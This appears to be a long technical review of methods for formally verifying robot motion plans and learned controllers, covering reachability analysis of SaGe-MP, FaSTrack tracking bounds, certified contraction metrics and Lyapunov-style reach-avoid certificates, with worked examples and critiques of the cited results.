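The physical robot was a differential-drive vehicle, which steers by turning its two wheels at different speeds. It followed Gemini's plans in two tasks. In the first it had to avoid all the food and drink in the scene, and in the second it had to pass over the burger. The robot stayed inside the computed reachable sets in both tasks.

If the robot had left the guaranteed limits, then, assuming the software was correct, either the unicycle equations or the disturbance bound would have been wrong for that floor and those wheels. The runs could have exposed such an error but did not, which is some evidence that both were right there. The runs also showed that a controller trained entirely in simulation, on smoother reference paths, could handle straight segments and corners on a real robot.

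However, a robot can easily stay inside a loose set even when the assumption behind the proof is wrong. In the doorway example, a disturbance of up to 0.05 metres can push the robot at most 0.1 metres off its line, but a slack verifier put that limit at 0.5 metres. If the real disturbance is 0.2 metres, four times what was assumed, the offset can reach 0.4 metres and the robot still stays inside the computed set. On a route with an obstacle 0.6 metres away, the robot would not collide, and the engineer would use the same false disturbance bound in the next room.

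The same recordings allow a stricter test, which compares each measured state with the model's prediction from the previous measured state and control input. If the disturbance is additive, the difference must lie within $W$, apart from measurement error. One run of 100 states gives 99 such checks, and the looseness of the reachable sets affects none of them. Nath and colleagues do not report this comparison. They also do not report how often they repeated each task, how many of Gemini's plans they rejected first, or whether anyone pushed the robot to see how it recovered.

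The reach-avoid check also leaves out one requirement of the burger task, that the robot pass over the burger. This has to happen at only one step, whereas the safe set expresses conditions that must hold at every step, such as "never touch the other food." A verifier could prove that the robot passes over the burger by finding a step $k$ at which the whole of $\hat R_k$ lies over it, but Nath and colleagues do not describe such a check. The robot did drive over the burger in a run where Gemini had located it correctly.

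### Publication and follow-up tests

SaGe-MP appeared in June 2026 at ICRA, a large robotics conference, with the same abstract as the 2025 preprint. Chou's online publication list, *Journal Papers*, links to the paper and a video but not to code, although several neighbouring entries do link to code. No independent replication appears to have been published by December 2026. Anyone attempting one would have to rewrite the software, train new planners and controllers, and guess the goal sets.

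*Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2026), from the same group, is the closest thing to a follow-up test. It uses SaGe-MP as a baseline for a method called ScaRe-Kro, which learns a change of variables that makes the robot's motion almost linear. The verifier then only has to bound the networks that translate into and out of those variables, instead of a nonlinear loop at every step. ScaRe-Kro then widens the reachable sets by an error margin estimated from test runs.

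The comparison gives computing times and the average logarithm of the sets' volume, where a lower value means tighter sets. ScaRe-Kro has two volume figures, one with an error margin estimated for a single reference and one with a margin that the robot can reuse for any reference from the same planner.

| System | SaGe-MP time | ScaRe-Kro time | SaGe-MP log-volume | ScaRe-Kro, single reference | ScaRe-Kro, reusable margin |
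|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 51.95 s | 0.32 s | −3.98 | −11.54 | −8.69 |
| Planar quadcopter | 59.85 s | 0.40 s | −18.71 | −21.49 | −5.33 |
| 12-state quadcopter | 2,153.45 s | 0.68 s | −30.32 | −42.95 | −35.28 |

A speed-up of 150 to 3,000 times is large enough to change what a robot can do, and for the 12-state quadcopter ScaRe-Kro covered 200 steps instead of 100. The tightness of the sets is less consistent, and with the reusable margin, the planar quadcopter's sets are much looser than SaGe-MP's. If the logarithms are natural, the sets are about nine times as wide in each state variable on average, which could easily determine whether a plan passes in a workspace 5 metres across.

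The SaGe-MP times match those in the original paper to the hundredth of a second, so they were almost certainly copied from it rather than measured again. The first two are for the learned models, which were the faster cases. The problems also differ, since ScaRe-Kro has no disturbance term and its sets contain the robot's trajectory with 99% probability in these tests, for references and starting states drawn from the same distribution as its test runs. It also requires references that obey the equations of motion, which a conventional trajectory optimiser supplied for these three systems. Nath and colleagues have therefore not shown that ScaRe-Kro works on the jagged or infeasible plans from diffusion models and Gemini that SaGe-MP was built to handle. Shen and Chou's faster verifier does have public code and a hardware demonstration, but they did not rerun the SaGe-MP cases with it either.

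None of these tests resembles a crowded building. In the SaGe-MP flights, the quadcopter passes a single obstacle, either a circle in the planar workspace or a sphere with a radius of 1 metre in the three-dimensional one. No obstacle moves during any run, and the quick recheck of stored sets was for obstacles that had been rearranged beforehand. In a cluttered space, the planner should propose more paths that collide, and the verifier should reject more collision-free paths because the gaps are narrower. Both effects would raise the rejection rate, and dense simulation of the rejected plans could give a rough idea of how much each contributes. Nath and colleagues could measure the rejection rate with their existing software by counting how many references they draw, and how many fail at each check, in rooms with one, five and ten obstacles.

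## Tracking bounds that hold for every feasible reference

Computing the reachable sets for one SaGe-MP reference took between 52 seconds and 36 minutes, and the proof covers only that reference. An engineer can instead prove once, before any planning, that the robot stays within a distance $E$ of any reference it tracks from a broad class. Checking a new plan then takes only geometry. The program enlarges every obstacle by $E$, shrinks the goal by $E$ on each side, and checks that the reference avoids the enlarged obstacles and ends in the shrunken goal. For example, if the reference stays more than $\rho + E$ from the centre of a round obstacle of radius $\rho$, the robot stays more than $\rho$ from that centre and so misses the obstacle.

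However, $E$ has to cover the worst reference in the class, and the class has to include what the planner actually produces.

### A pursuit game between planner and tracker

FaSTrack, by Herbert and colleagues, obtains $E$ from a game between a simple planning model, such as a point that moves at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis, and a detailed tracking model of the robot with its control limits and disturbances. The tracker acts to minimize its distance from the planned point, while the planner and the disturbance act to maximize it. Because the bound covers this worst case, it holds for every path the planning model can produce, even though a real planner does not choose paths to maximize the distance.

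Suppose the doorway robot can correct its sideways offset by up to 0.1 metres per step, a disturbance shifts it by up to 0.05, and the planned line may shift by up to 0.04. A robot within 0.1 metres of the line can cancel its whole offset, so its offset after every later step is at most 0.09. If the line may shift by 0.06, the combined shift of 0.11 exceeds the correction, and the worst-case offset grows by 0.01 at every step. No fixed $E$ exists for such a planner, although FaSTrack can still compute a bound that widens with time.

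For a real robot, the relative state $r$ contains the robot's position relative to the planned point and the robot's other variables, such as velocity and tilt. Let $l(r)$ be the squared distance between robot and point. The value function is the largest error that the game ever produces from $r$ when both sides play as well as they can:

$$V(r) = \sup_{\text{planner, disturbance}}\ \inf_{\text{tracker}}\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ l(r(t))$$

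If the tracker plays optimally, $V$ never rises during the game, because the largest error over the remaining time cannot exceed the largest error over the whole time. A robot that starts with $V(r) \le \alpha$ therefore keeps $V \le \alpha$, and its squared error never exceeds $\alpha$. The smallest $\alpha$ is the minimum of $V$. In a 2021 extension, Herbert and colleagues computed a minimum of 0.004 for a car with five state variables, or a distance of about 0.065. In a simulation with random disturbances, the error stayed below 0.05. The robot needs the optimal tracking input only at the boundary of the set where $V \le \alpha$ and can use any controller inside it.

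Since $V$ does not depend on the obstacles or the route, the planner can change the route at any moment. FaSTrack can also keep a moving robot from following a series of safe plans into a state where no safe plan remains. If the planned point can stop instantly and the obstacles are stationary, staying in place is always a safe plan. The real robot cannot stop instantly, but the bubble already covers its overshoot.

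The computation needs a grid over the relative states. For the five-variable car, the grid had about 55 million points and took 23 hours, and Herbert and colleagues put the practical limit at five dimensions. They could handle a ten-state quadrotor only because its model splits into three independent parts with at most four variables each, which took about 12 hours. For a planned speed of 0.5 m/s along each axis and wind of 0.1 m/s, $E$ was 0.81 metres in the 2017 paper and about 0.9 metres in the 2021 paper. A doorway would have to be more than 1.6 metres wider than the quadrotor. The bound is large partly because it must hold even if the planned point reverses direction instantly at the worst possible time.

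The value function is also a numerical approximation. Herbert and colleagues enlarge the bubble by a small margin to allow for this, but they do not derive the margin from a bound on the grid error, so the computed $E$ is not strictly sound.

### Contraction

Contraction theory avoids the game by comparing two trajectories of the same controlled robot. If all trajectories converge to one another and the reference is one of them, the robot converges to the reference.

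Let $\dot x = f(x)$ be the robot's motion under feedback, and let $\delta$ be a very small difference between two trajectories. It changes at the rate $\dot\delta = J\delta$, where $J = \partial f/\partial x$ is the matrix of partial derivatives. Ordinary distance is often a poor measure of progress. Suppose the feedback turns a position error $p$ and a velocity error $v$ into an acceleration of $-2p-3v$. A robot that is off its line but has no velocity error must pick up speed to return, so $\sqrt{p^2+v^2}$ rises before it falls. Yet $2p+v$ decays at rate 1 from the start and $p+v$ decays at rate 2, so the weighted length

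$$\sqrt{(2p+v)^2 + (p+v)^2} = \sqrt{\delta^\top M \delta}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

always shrinks, at a rate of at least 1.

The matrix $M$ is a contraction metric. For nonlinear robots it usually has to vary with the state, so write $M(x)$, a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero difference a positive length. Differentiating the squared length gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\delta^\top M\delta\big) = \delta^\top\big(MJ + J^\top M + \dot M\big)\delta$$

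where $\dot M$ is the rate at which $M$ changes as the robot moves. The robot contracts at rate $c > 0$ in a region if, at every state there,

$$MJ + J^\top M + \dot M + 2cM \preceq 0$$

Here $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. When this inequality holds, the squared length shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2ct}$, so the length shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$.

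For trajectories that are further apart, join them by a path and add up the lengths of its small pieces. The distance $d(x,x')$ is the length of the shortest such path. Every piece shrinks, so

$$d(x(t),x'(t)) \le e^{-ct}\,d(x(0),x'(0))$$

as long as the trajectories and a shortest path between them stay in the region.

### The tube with and without disturbance

Obstacle checks need an ordinary distance. Suppose the eigenvalues of $M(x)$ always lie between $a$ and $b$. Then $d$ is at least $\sqrt a$ times the ordinary distance and, if the straight line between the two states stays in the region, at most $\sqrt b$ times it. Combining these gives the tube without disturbance:

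$$\|x(t)-x'(t)\| \le \sqrt{b/a}\;e^{-ct}\,\|x(0)-x'(0)\|$$

Now let a disturbance of size at most $\varepsilon$ act on $\dot x$. It can lengthen the path by at most $\sqrt b\,\varepsilon$ per second, while contraction shortens it by $c$ times its length $R$. Hence $\dot R \le -cR + \sqrt b\,\varepsilon$, and solving this inequality gives

$$\|x(t)-x'(t)\| \le \sqrt{b/a}\,\Big(e^{-ct}\,\|x(0)-x'(0)\| + \frac{\varepsilon}{c}\,(1-e^{-ct})\Big)$$

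The bound has the same form as the doorway robot's recursion. In the long run it settles at $\sqrt{b/a}\,\varepsilon/c$.

The factor $\sqrt{b/a}$ can make this bound very loose. For the two-variable example, the eigenvalues of $M$ are about 0.15 and 6.85, so the formula allows the initial error to grow almost sevenfold, although the true growth is never more than about 1%. A disturbance of up to 0.05 in the acceleration can push $p$ and $v$ to at most 0.025 each, but the formula allows a total error of 0.34.

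### From sampled checks to proofs

Older methods searched for the metric $M$ among polynomials and had to find a shortest path at every control step. In *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*, Sun, Jha and Fan (2020) trained one neural network for the metric and another for the controller. On a quadrotor, their controller took 0.4 milliseconds per step, compared with 12.6 for the polynomial method. Training needs no simulated trajectories because the contraction condition concerns one state at a time. The loss penalises positive eigenvalues at 130,000 sampled combinations of state, reference state and reference input.

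Samples leave gaps, which Sun and colleagues close with a Lipschitz argument. If the largest eigenvalue changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and it is below $-L\tau$ at a grid point, it is negative everywhere within $\tau$ of that point. They applied this to a four-state car with tracking errors within ±0.1 in each variable. There $L$ was 616.8, so a grid point with an eigenvalue of −1 would cover only states within 0.0016 of it. Nine quantities vary in the check, so halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by 512. One of the constants used to compute $L$ was the largest value found at 10,000 random points. The true maximum could be higher, so the result is not a proof even for this car.

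Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, replaced the grid with the verifier α,β-CROWN. They also avoided derivatives, which do not exist at the kinks of ReLU controllers, by comparing two nearby states directly. For a map $x_{k+1} = f(x_k)$ and a factor $\rho < 1$, the verifier proves that

$$\Delta^\top M(f(x))\,\Delta \;\le\; \rho^2\,\delta^\top M(x)\,\delta, \qquad \Delta = f(x+\delta)-f(x)$$

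for every $x$ in a region that the system never leaves and every small $\delta$ that keeps $x+\delta$ in the region. Small differences are enough because any path between two distant states divides into short pieces.

This produced the first formally verified contraction metric for a system with a neural state-feedback controller, in this case a pendulum. The proof took 5.8 hours and covered 89% of the region where Li and colleagues already knew the pendulum to be stable. A constant $M$ certified no useful region. But the pendulum and the three other test systems have only two state variables each, and none tracks a reference. Adding $\delta$ would double the number of variables, which would also make branch-and-bound harder for a quadrotor.

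### A certified metric for a ten-state quadrotor

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, build the proof of contraction into the training loss. They write the metric as $M = \Theta^\top\Theta + aI$, where a network outputs the triangular matrix $\Theta(x)$, so every eigenvalue of $M$ is at least $a$. A second network is the feedback policy $\pi(x)$. They use bound propagation to check whether the contraction inequality holds throughout a box of states.

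Bound propagation gives loose results on the usual form of the inequality, in which the same quantities appear several times. Harapanahalli and colleagues use an asymmetric matrix instead:

$$G = a(J+cI) + \Theta^\top\big[\dot\Theta + \Theta(J+cI)\big]$$

Adding $G$ to its transpose gives exactly the left side of the contraction inequality, so the condition is unchanged. But the order of calculation is different, so the terms in the square brackets can offset each other before they are multiplied by $\Theta^\top$.

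They show the effect with single numbers in place of matrices. Let $a = 0$ and $c = 0.5$, with $\Theta$ between 0.5 and 1, $\dot\Theta$ between −2 and −1.5, and $J$ between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts the bracket between −2.5 and 0, so $2G$ lies between −5 and 0 and the check passes. The usual form, with its terms multiplied out, gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, so the check fails for the same system.

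For ten state variables, $G$ has 100 entries, and bound propagation returns an interval for each. The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is a convex function of the entries, so its maximum occurs when every entry is at one end of its interval. That leaves $2^{100}$ matrices to check, more than $10^{30}$. A 1994 theorem by Jiří Rohn reduces the number to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Let $G^c$ contain the midpoints of the intervals and $G^\Delta$ their half-widths. For any vector $v$ and any matrix $A$ within the intervals,

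$$v^\top A v \;\le\; v^\top G^c v + |v|^\top G^\Delta |v|$$

Equality holds when entry $(i,j)$ takes its upper end if $v_i$ and $v_j$ have the same sign, and its lower end otherwise. The worst matrix therefore depends only on the signs of the ten components of $v$. (Reversing all ten signs gives the same matrix, so 512 checks would be enough.) The reduction itself adds no looseness, but the number of checks doubles with every state variable. It is 4,096 for 12 variables, which is easy, and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for 72.

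The training loss is the amount by which the worst eigenvalue exceeds zero, plus the amount by which the bound on $M$ exceeds $b$. Once the loss reaches zero, the current networks are certified for the whole box, apart from rounding errors. Training began with a box one hundredth of the intended size in each direction and enlarged it each time the loss reached zero. The program also divided the roll and pitch ranges into 100 parts, so one pass over the region involved 102,400 small matrices.

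Each network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer, including 62 seconds of compilation. The certified region extends 10 metres either side of the centre along each position axis, 5 m/s in each velocity, 22.5 degrees in roll and pitch, and 90 degrees in yaw. Within this region, thrust is between two thirds and four thirds of the quadrotor's weight.

### Tracking with two evaluations of the policy

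A policy that contracts by itself brings trajectories together, but not onto a chosen reference. Given a reference state $x'(t)$ and the input $u'(t)$ that produces it, Harapanahalli and colleagues use

$$u = \pi(x) - \pi(x') + u'$$

A robot on the reference receives exactly $u'$, so it stays there. The reference is therefore a trajectory of the controlled system, and contraction draws the other trajectories towards it. The calculation needs only two evaluations of $\pi$ and no search for a shortest path.

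The proof covered only the policy $\pi(x)$, and the extra input $u'-\pi(x')$ could break the contraction. The contraction still holds if the system is control-affine and each input moves the state along a Killing field, a direction of motion that leaves the metric's lengths unchanged. This quadrotor's four inputs are the rates of change of thrust, roll, pitch and yaw, so the Killing field condition holds if $\Theta$ depends only on position and velocity.

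The theorem also requires a reference that obeys the equations of motion exactly, and a tube around it that lies inside the certified region. A robot that starts in the tube then converges to the reference at rate $c$. Starting in the region is not enough, because certifying the region does not prove that the robot stays in it. In one simulation of 100 random starts, some trajectories left the region, then returned and converged, but the theorem does not cover them.

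### What the constants allow

The quadrotor's metric has $a = 1$, $b = 50$ and $c = 0.1$. Computing the metric tube exactly would require searching for shortest paths, so Harapanahalli and colleagues suggest a simpler test with ordinary balls. If a ball of radius $\bar R$ around every reference state fits inside the region, the robot may start anywhere within $\sqrt{a/b}\,\bar R = 0.14\,\bar R$ of the reference.

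This radius combines metres, metres per second and radians as if they were the same unit, so the narrowest side of the region limits it. Roll and pitch may reach only $\pi/8$, about 0.39 radians, so $\bar R$ is below 0.39 even for a reference that stays level. The permitted starting deviation is then about 0.055, or 5.5 centimetres if only the position deviates. By comparison, the corners of the starting cube that SaGe-MP certified for its 12-state quadcopter are 17 centimetres from the centre. The exact metric tube may allow a larger deviation.

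The Euclidean bound at time $t$ is $\sqrt{50}\,e^{-0.1t} \approx 7.07\,e^{-0.1t}$ times the starting deviation. It stays above the starting deviation until $t = 10\ln 7.07 \approx 19.6$ seconds. At the end of a five-second flight, it is still 4.3 times the starting deviation.

A planner can often avoid a starting deviation by beginning the reference at the robot's measured state. The 2026 theorem then adds little, because it assumes no disturbances, and without them a perfect model would follow the reference with no feedback. Inserting the theorem's constants into the earlier formula, which covers disturbances, gives a long-run bound of $70.7\,\varepsilon$. If wind changes the acceleration by up to 0.1 m/s², about a hundredth of gravity, the bound is 2.8 after five seconds and 7.1 in the long run. Both exceed the 0.39 available in roll and pitch, so the tube leaves the region and the proof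 no longer applies. The simulated quadrotor converged much faster than these constants suggest, so a metric with a smaller $b/a$ or a larger $c$ may well exist, and the loss function could be used to search for one.

### Control limits

The theorem also assumes that the quadrotor can carry out whatever input the formula returns. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave bounded inputs to future work.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Robust Tracking Control*, address this problem by reserving part of the control range for feedback. They compute a tube around the reference for a bounded disturbance. The planner may use an input $u'$ only if $u'$ plus the feedback correction stays within the limits for every state in the tube. If the roll rate is limited to 2 radians per second and feedback may need up to 0.5 anywhere in the tube, the planner can use up to 1.5. Jin and colleagues train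 their metric on samples, so they have not proved that their tube holds. With a verified metric, bound propagation could bound the largest value of $\pi(x)-\pi(x')$ over the tube, which would make the reserve rigorous too.

FaSTrack needs no such repair, since its game already includes the control limits and the disturbance. It gives up scalability instead.

### Repairing a generated plan

A generative planner's path usually comes without control inputs and may be infeasible. This matters less for FaSTrack because its planning model can be a point that changes velocity instantly, so straight lines with corners are acceptable. Herbert and colleagues assigned times to a geometric planner's output to keep it below the speed limit, and the same step would work for waypoints from a diffusion model or a vision-language model.

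Contraction requires the pair $(x', u')$. A quadrotor is differentially flat, which means a smooth curve of positions and yaw angles determines the rest of its state and its inputs. The curve's acceleration fixes the thrust and tilt, and the next derivative fixes how fast they must change. Harapanahalli and colleagues built their references this way from curves with three continuous derivatives.

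Raw planner output is rarely that smooth. If successive points 0.05 seconds apart are wrong by 1 centimetre in alternating directions, differentiating twice produces accelerations of 16 m/s² from the errors alone. In level flight, a tilt of 22.5 degrees gives only about 4 m/s². The program therefore has to fit a smooth curve to the points before it differentiates.

Repairing a path with corners means rounding them as well as smoothing out noise. If the reference may tilt by only half the permitted angle, to leave room for a tube, its sideways acceleration can reach about 1.95 m/s². Turning at speed $s$ with radius $r$ takes an acceleration of $s^2/r$, so at 1 m/s the turn needs a radius of 0.51 metres and misses a right-angled corner by about 0.21 metres. At 2 m/s both distances are four times as large. A curve whose acceleration changes smoothly needs somewhat more space. The repaired path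 can therefore cut across an obstacle that the original avoided, so the collision check has to come after the repair.

Slowing the plan down is often the simplest repair. Halving the speed along a smooth path keeps the path's shape and cuts every acceleration to a quarter. But the plan then takes twice as long, so the robot may miss a deadline or meet a moving obstacle in a different place. For robots without the flatness property, *PAD-TRO*'s repair has the advantage of supplying $u'$ as well as $x'$.

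A small remaining error need not end the proof. If the reference violates the equations of motion by at most $\eta$, the violation stretches the path between robot and reference just as a disturbance does, and the long-run bound becomes

$$\sqrt{b/a}\;\frac{\varepsilon+\eta}{c}$$

With the quadrotor's constants, however, a mismatch of only 0.05 m/s between the planned velocity and the planned change in position adds 3.5 to the bound. SaGe-MP avoids this problem because it verifies the tracked motion itself.

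### One bound for all plans or one proof per plan

| | FaSTrack | Certified contraction | SaGe-MP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test system | 10-state quadrotor, split into three parts | 10-state quadrotor | 12-state quadcopter |
| References covered | Any path within the planning model's speed limit | Any feasible path whose tube fits in the certified region | One |
| Computation before planning | About 12 hours | 644 s | Controller training only |
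| Computation for each plan | Collision check | Repair, tube check and collision check | 2,153 s |
| Disturbances | Included | Not included | Included |
| Control limits | Included | Not included | Only if added to the model |

SaGe-MP could certify about 20 references in the 12 hours FaSTrack took. Training the contraction controller took less time than certifying one reference. The quadrotor models differ and the contraction result omits disturbances, but the difference in computation time per plan is large enough to matter anyway.

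A proof for one plan can give a much tighter bound, because it has to cover only the manoeuvres in that plan. A robot that flies straight past a table needs little clearance there, even if it would need far more after a sudden reversal. FaSTrack's bubble for the quadrotor is always at least 1.6 metres wide. Nath and colleagues report a log-volume for the 12-state SaGe-MP quadcopter that corresponds to an average width of about 0.08 per state variable, assuming natural logarithms and a volume over all 12 variables. The speeds, disturbances and units differ too much for an exact ratio. Still, a robot with its own proof for each plan could fly through many gaps that the universal bound would rule out.

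A large $E$ also makes a learned planner's paths more likely to be rejected. If the demonstrators passed obstacles at half a metre, the planner's paths will too, and a bound of 0.81 metres will rule out nearly all of them. Enlarging the obstacles in the planner's input may help, but the program still has to check the resulting paths.

The two approaches can share a controller. Once a reference is fixed, $\pi(x')$ and $u'$ are constants at each time step, so the contraction controller adds only one copy of $\pi$, with 64 hidden neurons, to each step of a reachability calculation. A program could immediately accept any plan that clears the enlarged obstacles and run the slower reachability calculation only for plans that come closer, such as those through narrow gaps. The robot would have to be able to wait at the gap for the result.

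## Certificate functions and symbolic controllers

A SaGe-MP proof covers only $K$ steps of the robot's motion. A certificate function needs no horizon, because each of its conditions involves at most one step. The oldest kind is the Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that falls at every step until the system comes to rest, as friction drains the energy of a rolling ball. If the function is also high on unsafe states, it can prove avoidance as well as arrival.

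### A function that falls until the robot arrives

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use three conditions. Let $X_U$ be the set of unsafe states. A function $V$ is a reach-while-avoid certificate if there are numbers $\alpha > \beta$ and $\varepsilon > 0$ such that

$$V(x) \le \beta \ \text{ for } x \in X_I, \qquad V(x) \ge \alpha \ \text{ for } x \in X_U$$

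$$V(x) - V(f(x,\pi(x))) \ge \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } x \notin X_G \text{ with } V(x) \le \beta$$

The robot starts with $V \le \beta$, and each step outside the goal lowers $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$. It therefore cannot enter $X_U$, where $V$ is at least $\alpha$, on the way to the goal. After $n$ steps without reaching the goal, $V$ is at most $\beta - n\varepsilon$. If $V$ never falls below $m$ outside the goal, the robot must arrive within about $(\beta-m)/\varepsilon$ steps.

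In the doorway example, the robot's offset from the line follows $y_{k+1} = 0.5\,y_k + w_k$, with a disturbance of at most 0.05. The robot starts within 0.4 metres of the line and must get within 0.15, and the door frame begins at 0.5. Let $V = |y|$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The next offset is at most $0.5|y| + 0.05$, so $V$ falls by at least $0.5|y| - 0.05$, which is more than 0.025 everywhere outside the goal. The robot therefore arrives within (0.4 − 0.15)/0.025 = 10 steps. Reachable sets would give a tighter bound of three steps, but the engineer would have to compute at least three of them.

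If the goal were to get within 0.1 metres, the guaranteed fall would shrink to zero at the edge of the goal region, so no positive $\varepsilon$ would work.

Checking the third condition involves one copy of the controller and the equations of motion, so looseness in the bounds cannot accumulate over time. The drawbacks are that someone has to find $V$ and the verifier has to check a whole region of states.

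### Checking a level set inside a box

The third condition applies on a level set, the states with $V(x) \le \beta$, which can have almost any shape, but the verifier α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. One workaround is to prove that $V$ decreases everywhere in a box and then choose a level set that fits inside. Li and colleagues consider this too conservative in their tutorial on the verifier. The corners of the box may contain states from which the controller cannot recover, and the proof then fails even if the certificate is valid.

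They instead rewrite the condition as an implication. "If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B". With an extra alternative for the goal, the claim for every $x$ in a surrounding box $\mathcal B$ becomes

$$V(x) > \beta \ \ \text{or}\ \ x \in X_G \ \ \text{or}\ \ \big(V(x) - V(f(x,\pi(x))) \ge \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ f(x,\pi(x)) \in \mathcal B\big)$$

During branch-and-bound, the verifier can discard a smaller box as soon as one alternative holds throughout it. For the doorway robot, let $\mathcal B$ run from −0.6 to 0.6. Between −0.15 and 0.15, the robot is in the goal. Between 0.15 and 0.45, the offset falls by at least 0.025, and above 0.45, $V$ exceeds $\beta$. The negative side is symmetric, so five pieces complete the proof.

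The next state must lie in $\mathcal B$ because $V$ has been checked only inside that box. $V$ is a neural network and could have low values outside it, so a robot could jump out of the box and still satisfy the decrease condition, with no guarantee about where it goes next.

The check treats a bounded disturbance as extra inputs. Suppose $V$ at the next state is at most $(1-\kappa)V(x) + \nu$ for every disturbance. From any state with $V \le \rho$, the next value is at most $(1-\kappa)\rho + \nu$, which is no more than $\rho$ if $\nu/\kappa \le \rho$. For the doorway robot, $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0.05$, so $\rho$ must be at least 0.1 metres, the same limit as before.

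The simpler workaround can be good enough for small systems. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) prove the decrease condition over a box, enlarge the box to include every state reachable from it in one step, and find the lowest value of $V$ in the added rim. A robot that starts in the original box with $V$ below this value can never reach the rim. Their most successful network is positive away from the resting point by construction, so the verifier has one fewer condition to check. Training and verification took about four minutes for a pendulum and under three minutes for a path-following vehicle.

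On the pendulum, the region certified with this network was on average 2.5 times as large as the one certified with a plain quadratic function, but on the vehicle the quadratic function's region was 2.3 times as large as the network's. Both systems have only two state variables. The proofs cover stability, not obstacles, and exclude a small neighbourhood of the resting point, where the decrease is too small to verify.

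### Training against counterexamples

Counterexample-guided training alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts $V$, and often the controller too, until the conditions hold at every sampled state. The verifier then searches the whole region for a violation. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the training data and trains again. Mandal and colleagues also add states close to the violation, because the network might otherwise correct the violation at that state and few others. The loop ends when the verifier proves that the conditions hold or when time runs out, and a proof is not guaranteed.

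Li and colleagues point out that such loops usually need a carefully chosen starting network and can produce networks that are hard to verify. They prefer certified training, which computes the verifier's bound over each small box and adjusts the weights to improve it. On a planar quadrotor, verification was five times as fast.

Mandal and colleagues applied the loop to a simulated spacecraft that docks with another in two dimensions, so the state consists of two positions and two velocities. The spacecraft has to reach a square 0.7 metres wide without exceeding a speed limit that tightens as it approaches, from about 0.22 m/s at 10 metres to 0.2 m/s at the dock. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced controllers that nearly always docked but differed widely in safety. One with two layers of 32 neurons was safe in 5% of 4,000 simulated runs, while one with two layers of 64 was safe in all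 of them.

For verification, the controller had 40 hidden neurons and the certificate had 60. Even at these sizes, the basic loop succeeded in only one of 25 attempts, each limited to 12 hours, but two changes made the method usable.

The first was filtering, in which a short piece of code around the network sets $V$ to a fixed low value in the goal and a fixed high value on unsafe states. The condition on $X_U$ then holds automatically, and the network no longer has to learn the boundaries of either set. The verifier must still check that no step from the level set ends in an unsafe state. With filtering, the loop produced proofs for starting positions up to 3 metres from the dock along each axis, but not up to 4 metres.

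The second was composition, in which a controller and certificate are first made to work near the dock, and their level set then becomes the goal for another pair that covers a larger area. A simple rule selects the controller and switches when the spacecraft enters the next level set. Five such stages covered starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis, an area 13 times as large, in a little over nine hours.

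The proof of arrival gives a very loose time bound because the verified decrease $\varepsilon$ was only $10^{-7}$. The certificate alone would allow ten million steps for every unit by which $V$ has to fall, or about 116 days with one-second steps, whereas most of the simulated controllers docked in 50 to 60 steps. The margin is also comparable to the rounding error of one single-precision operation. The training target was a decrease of $10^{-4}$ at the sampled states, so a proof with a larger $\varepsilon$ may be possible.

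Later work has made more progress in covering new kinds of systems than in scaling to larger ones. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists growing networks and state dimensions as continuing difficulties for this kind of verification. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) gives each robot in a team its own Lyapunov and barrier functions instead of using one large certificate for the whole team. Each barrier function depends only on the robot and its neighbours, and certificates from a small team can carry over to a larger one with the same structure. *LLM2Cert* (2026) replaces the learner with a language model that proposes certificates, which a logic solver or the proof checker Lean checks.

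### A probability of success under random disturbances

A certificate that must fall under every disturbance does not exist if a rare gust can push the robot into an obstacle. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, assume a known probability distribution for the disturbance and require $V$ to fall only on average. They call such a function a reach-avoid supermartingale. For a success probability of at least $p < 1$, the conditions are $V \ge 0$ everywhere, $V \le 1$ on the starting set, $V \ge 1/(1-p)$ on the unsafe set, and

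$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[V(f(x,\pi(x),w))\big] \le V(x) - \varepsilon$$

at every state outside the goal where $V(x) \le 1/(1-p)$.

A gambler who starts with one coin and never has favourable odds has at most a 1/10 chance of ever holding ten coins, since otherwise the average holding would exceed one. By the same argument, $V$ starts at 1 or below and reaches $1/(1-p)$ with probability at most $1-p$. $V$ also cannot stay below this level forever without the robot reaching the goal, because until then it decreases by at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average and cannot become negative. The robot therefore reaches the goal with probability at least $p$.

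Suppose a robot starts two squares from its dock and at each step moves one square closer with probability 0.8 or one square away with probability 0.2. A drop lies six squares from the dock. Let $V = 2^{y-2}$, where $y$ is the distance to the dock in squares. $V$ decreases on average, because its expected value after a step is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.8$ times its current value. Since $V$ is 1 at the start and 16 at the drop, the robot reaches the drop with probability at most 1/16, so it reaches the dock with probability at least 93.75%. The true probability is 99.6%. Using base 3 instead of 2 raises the proven bound to about 98.8%, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the choice of $V$.

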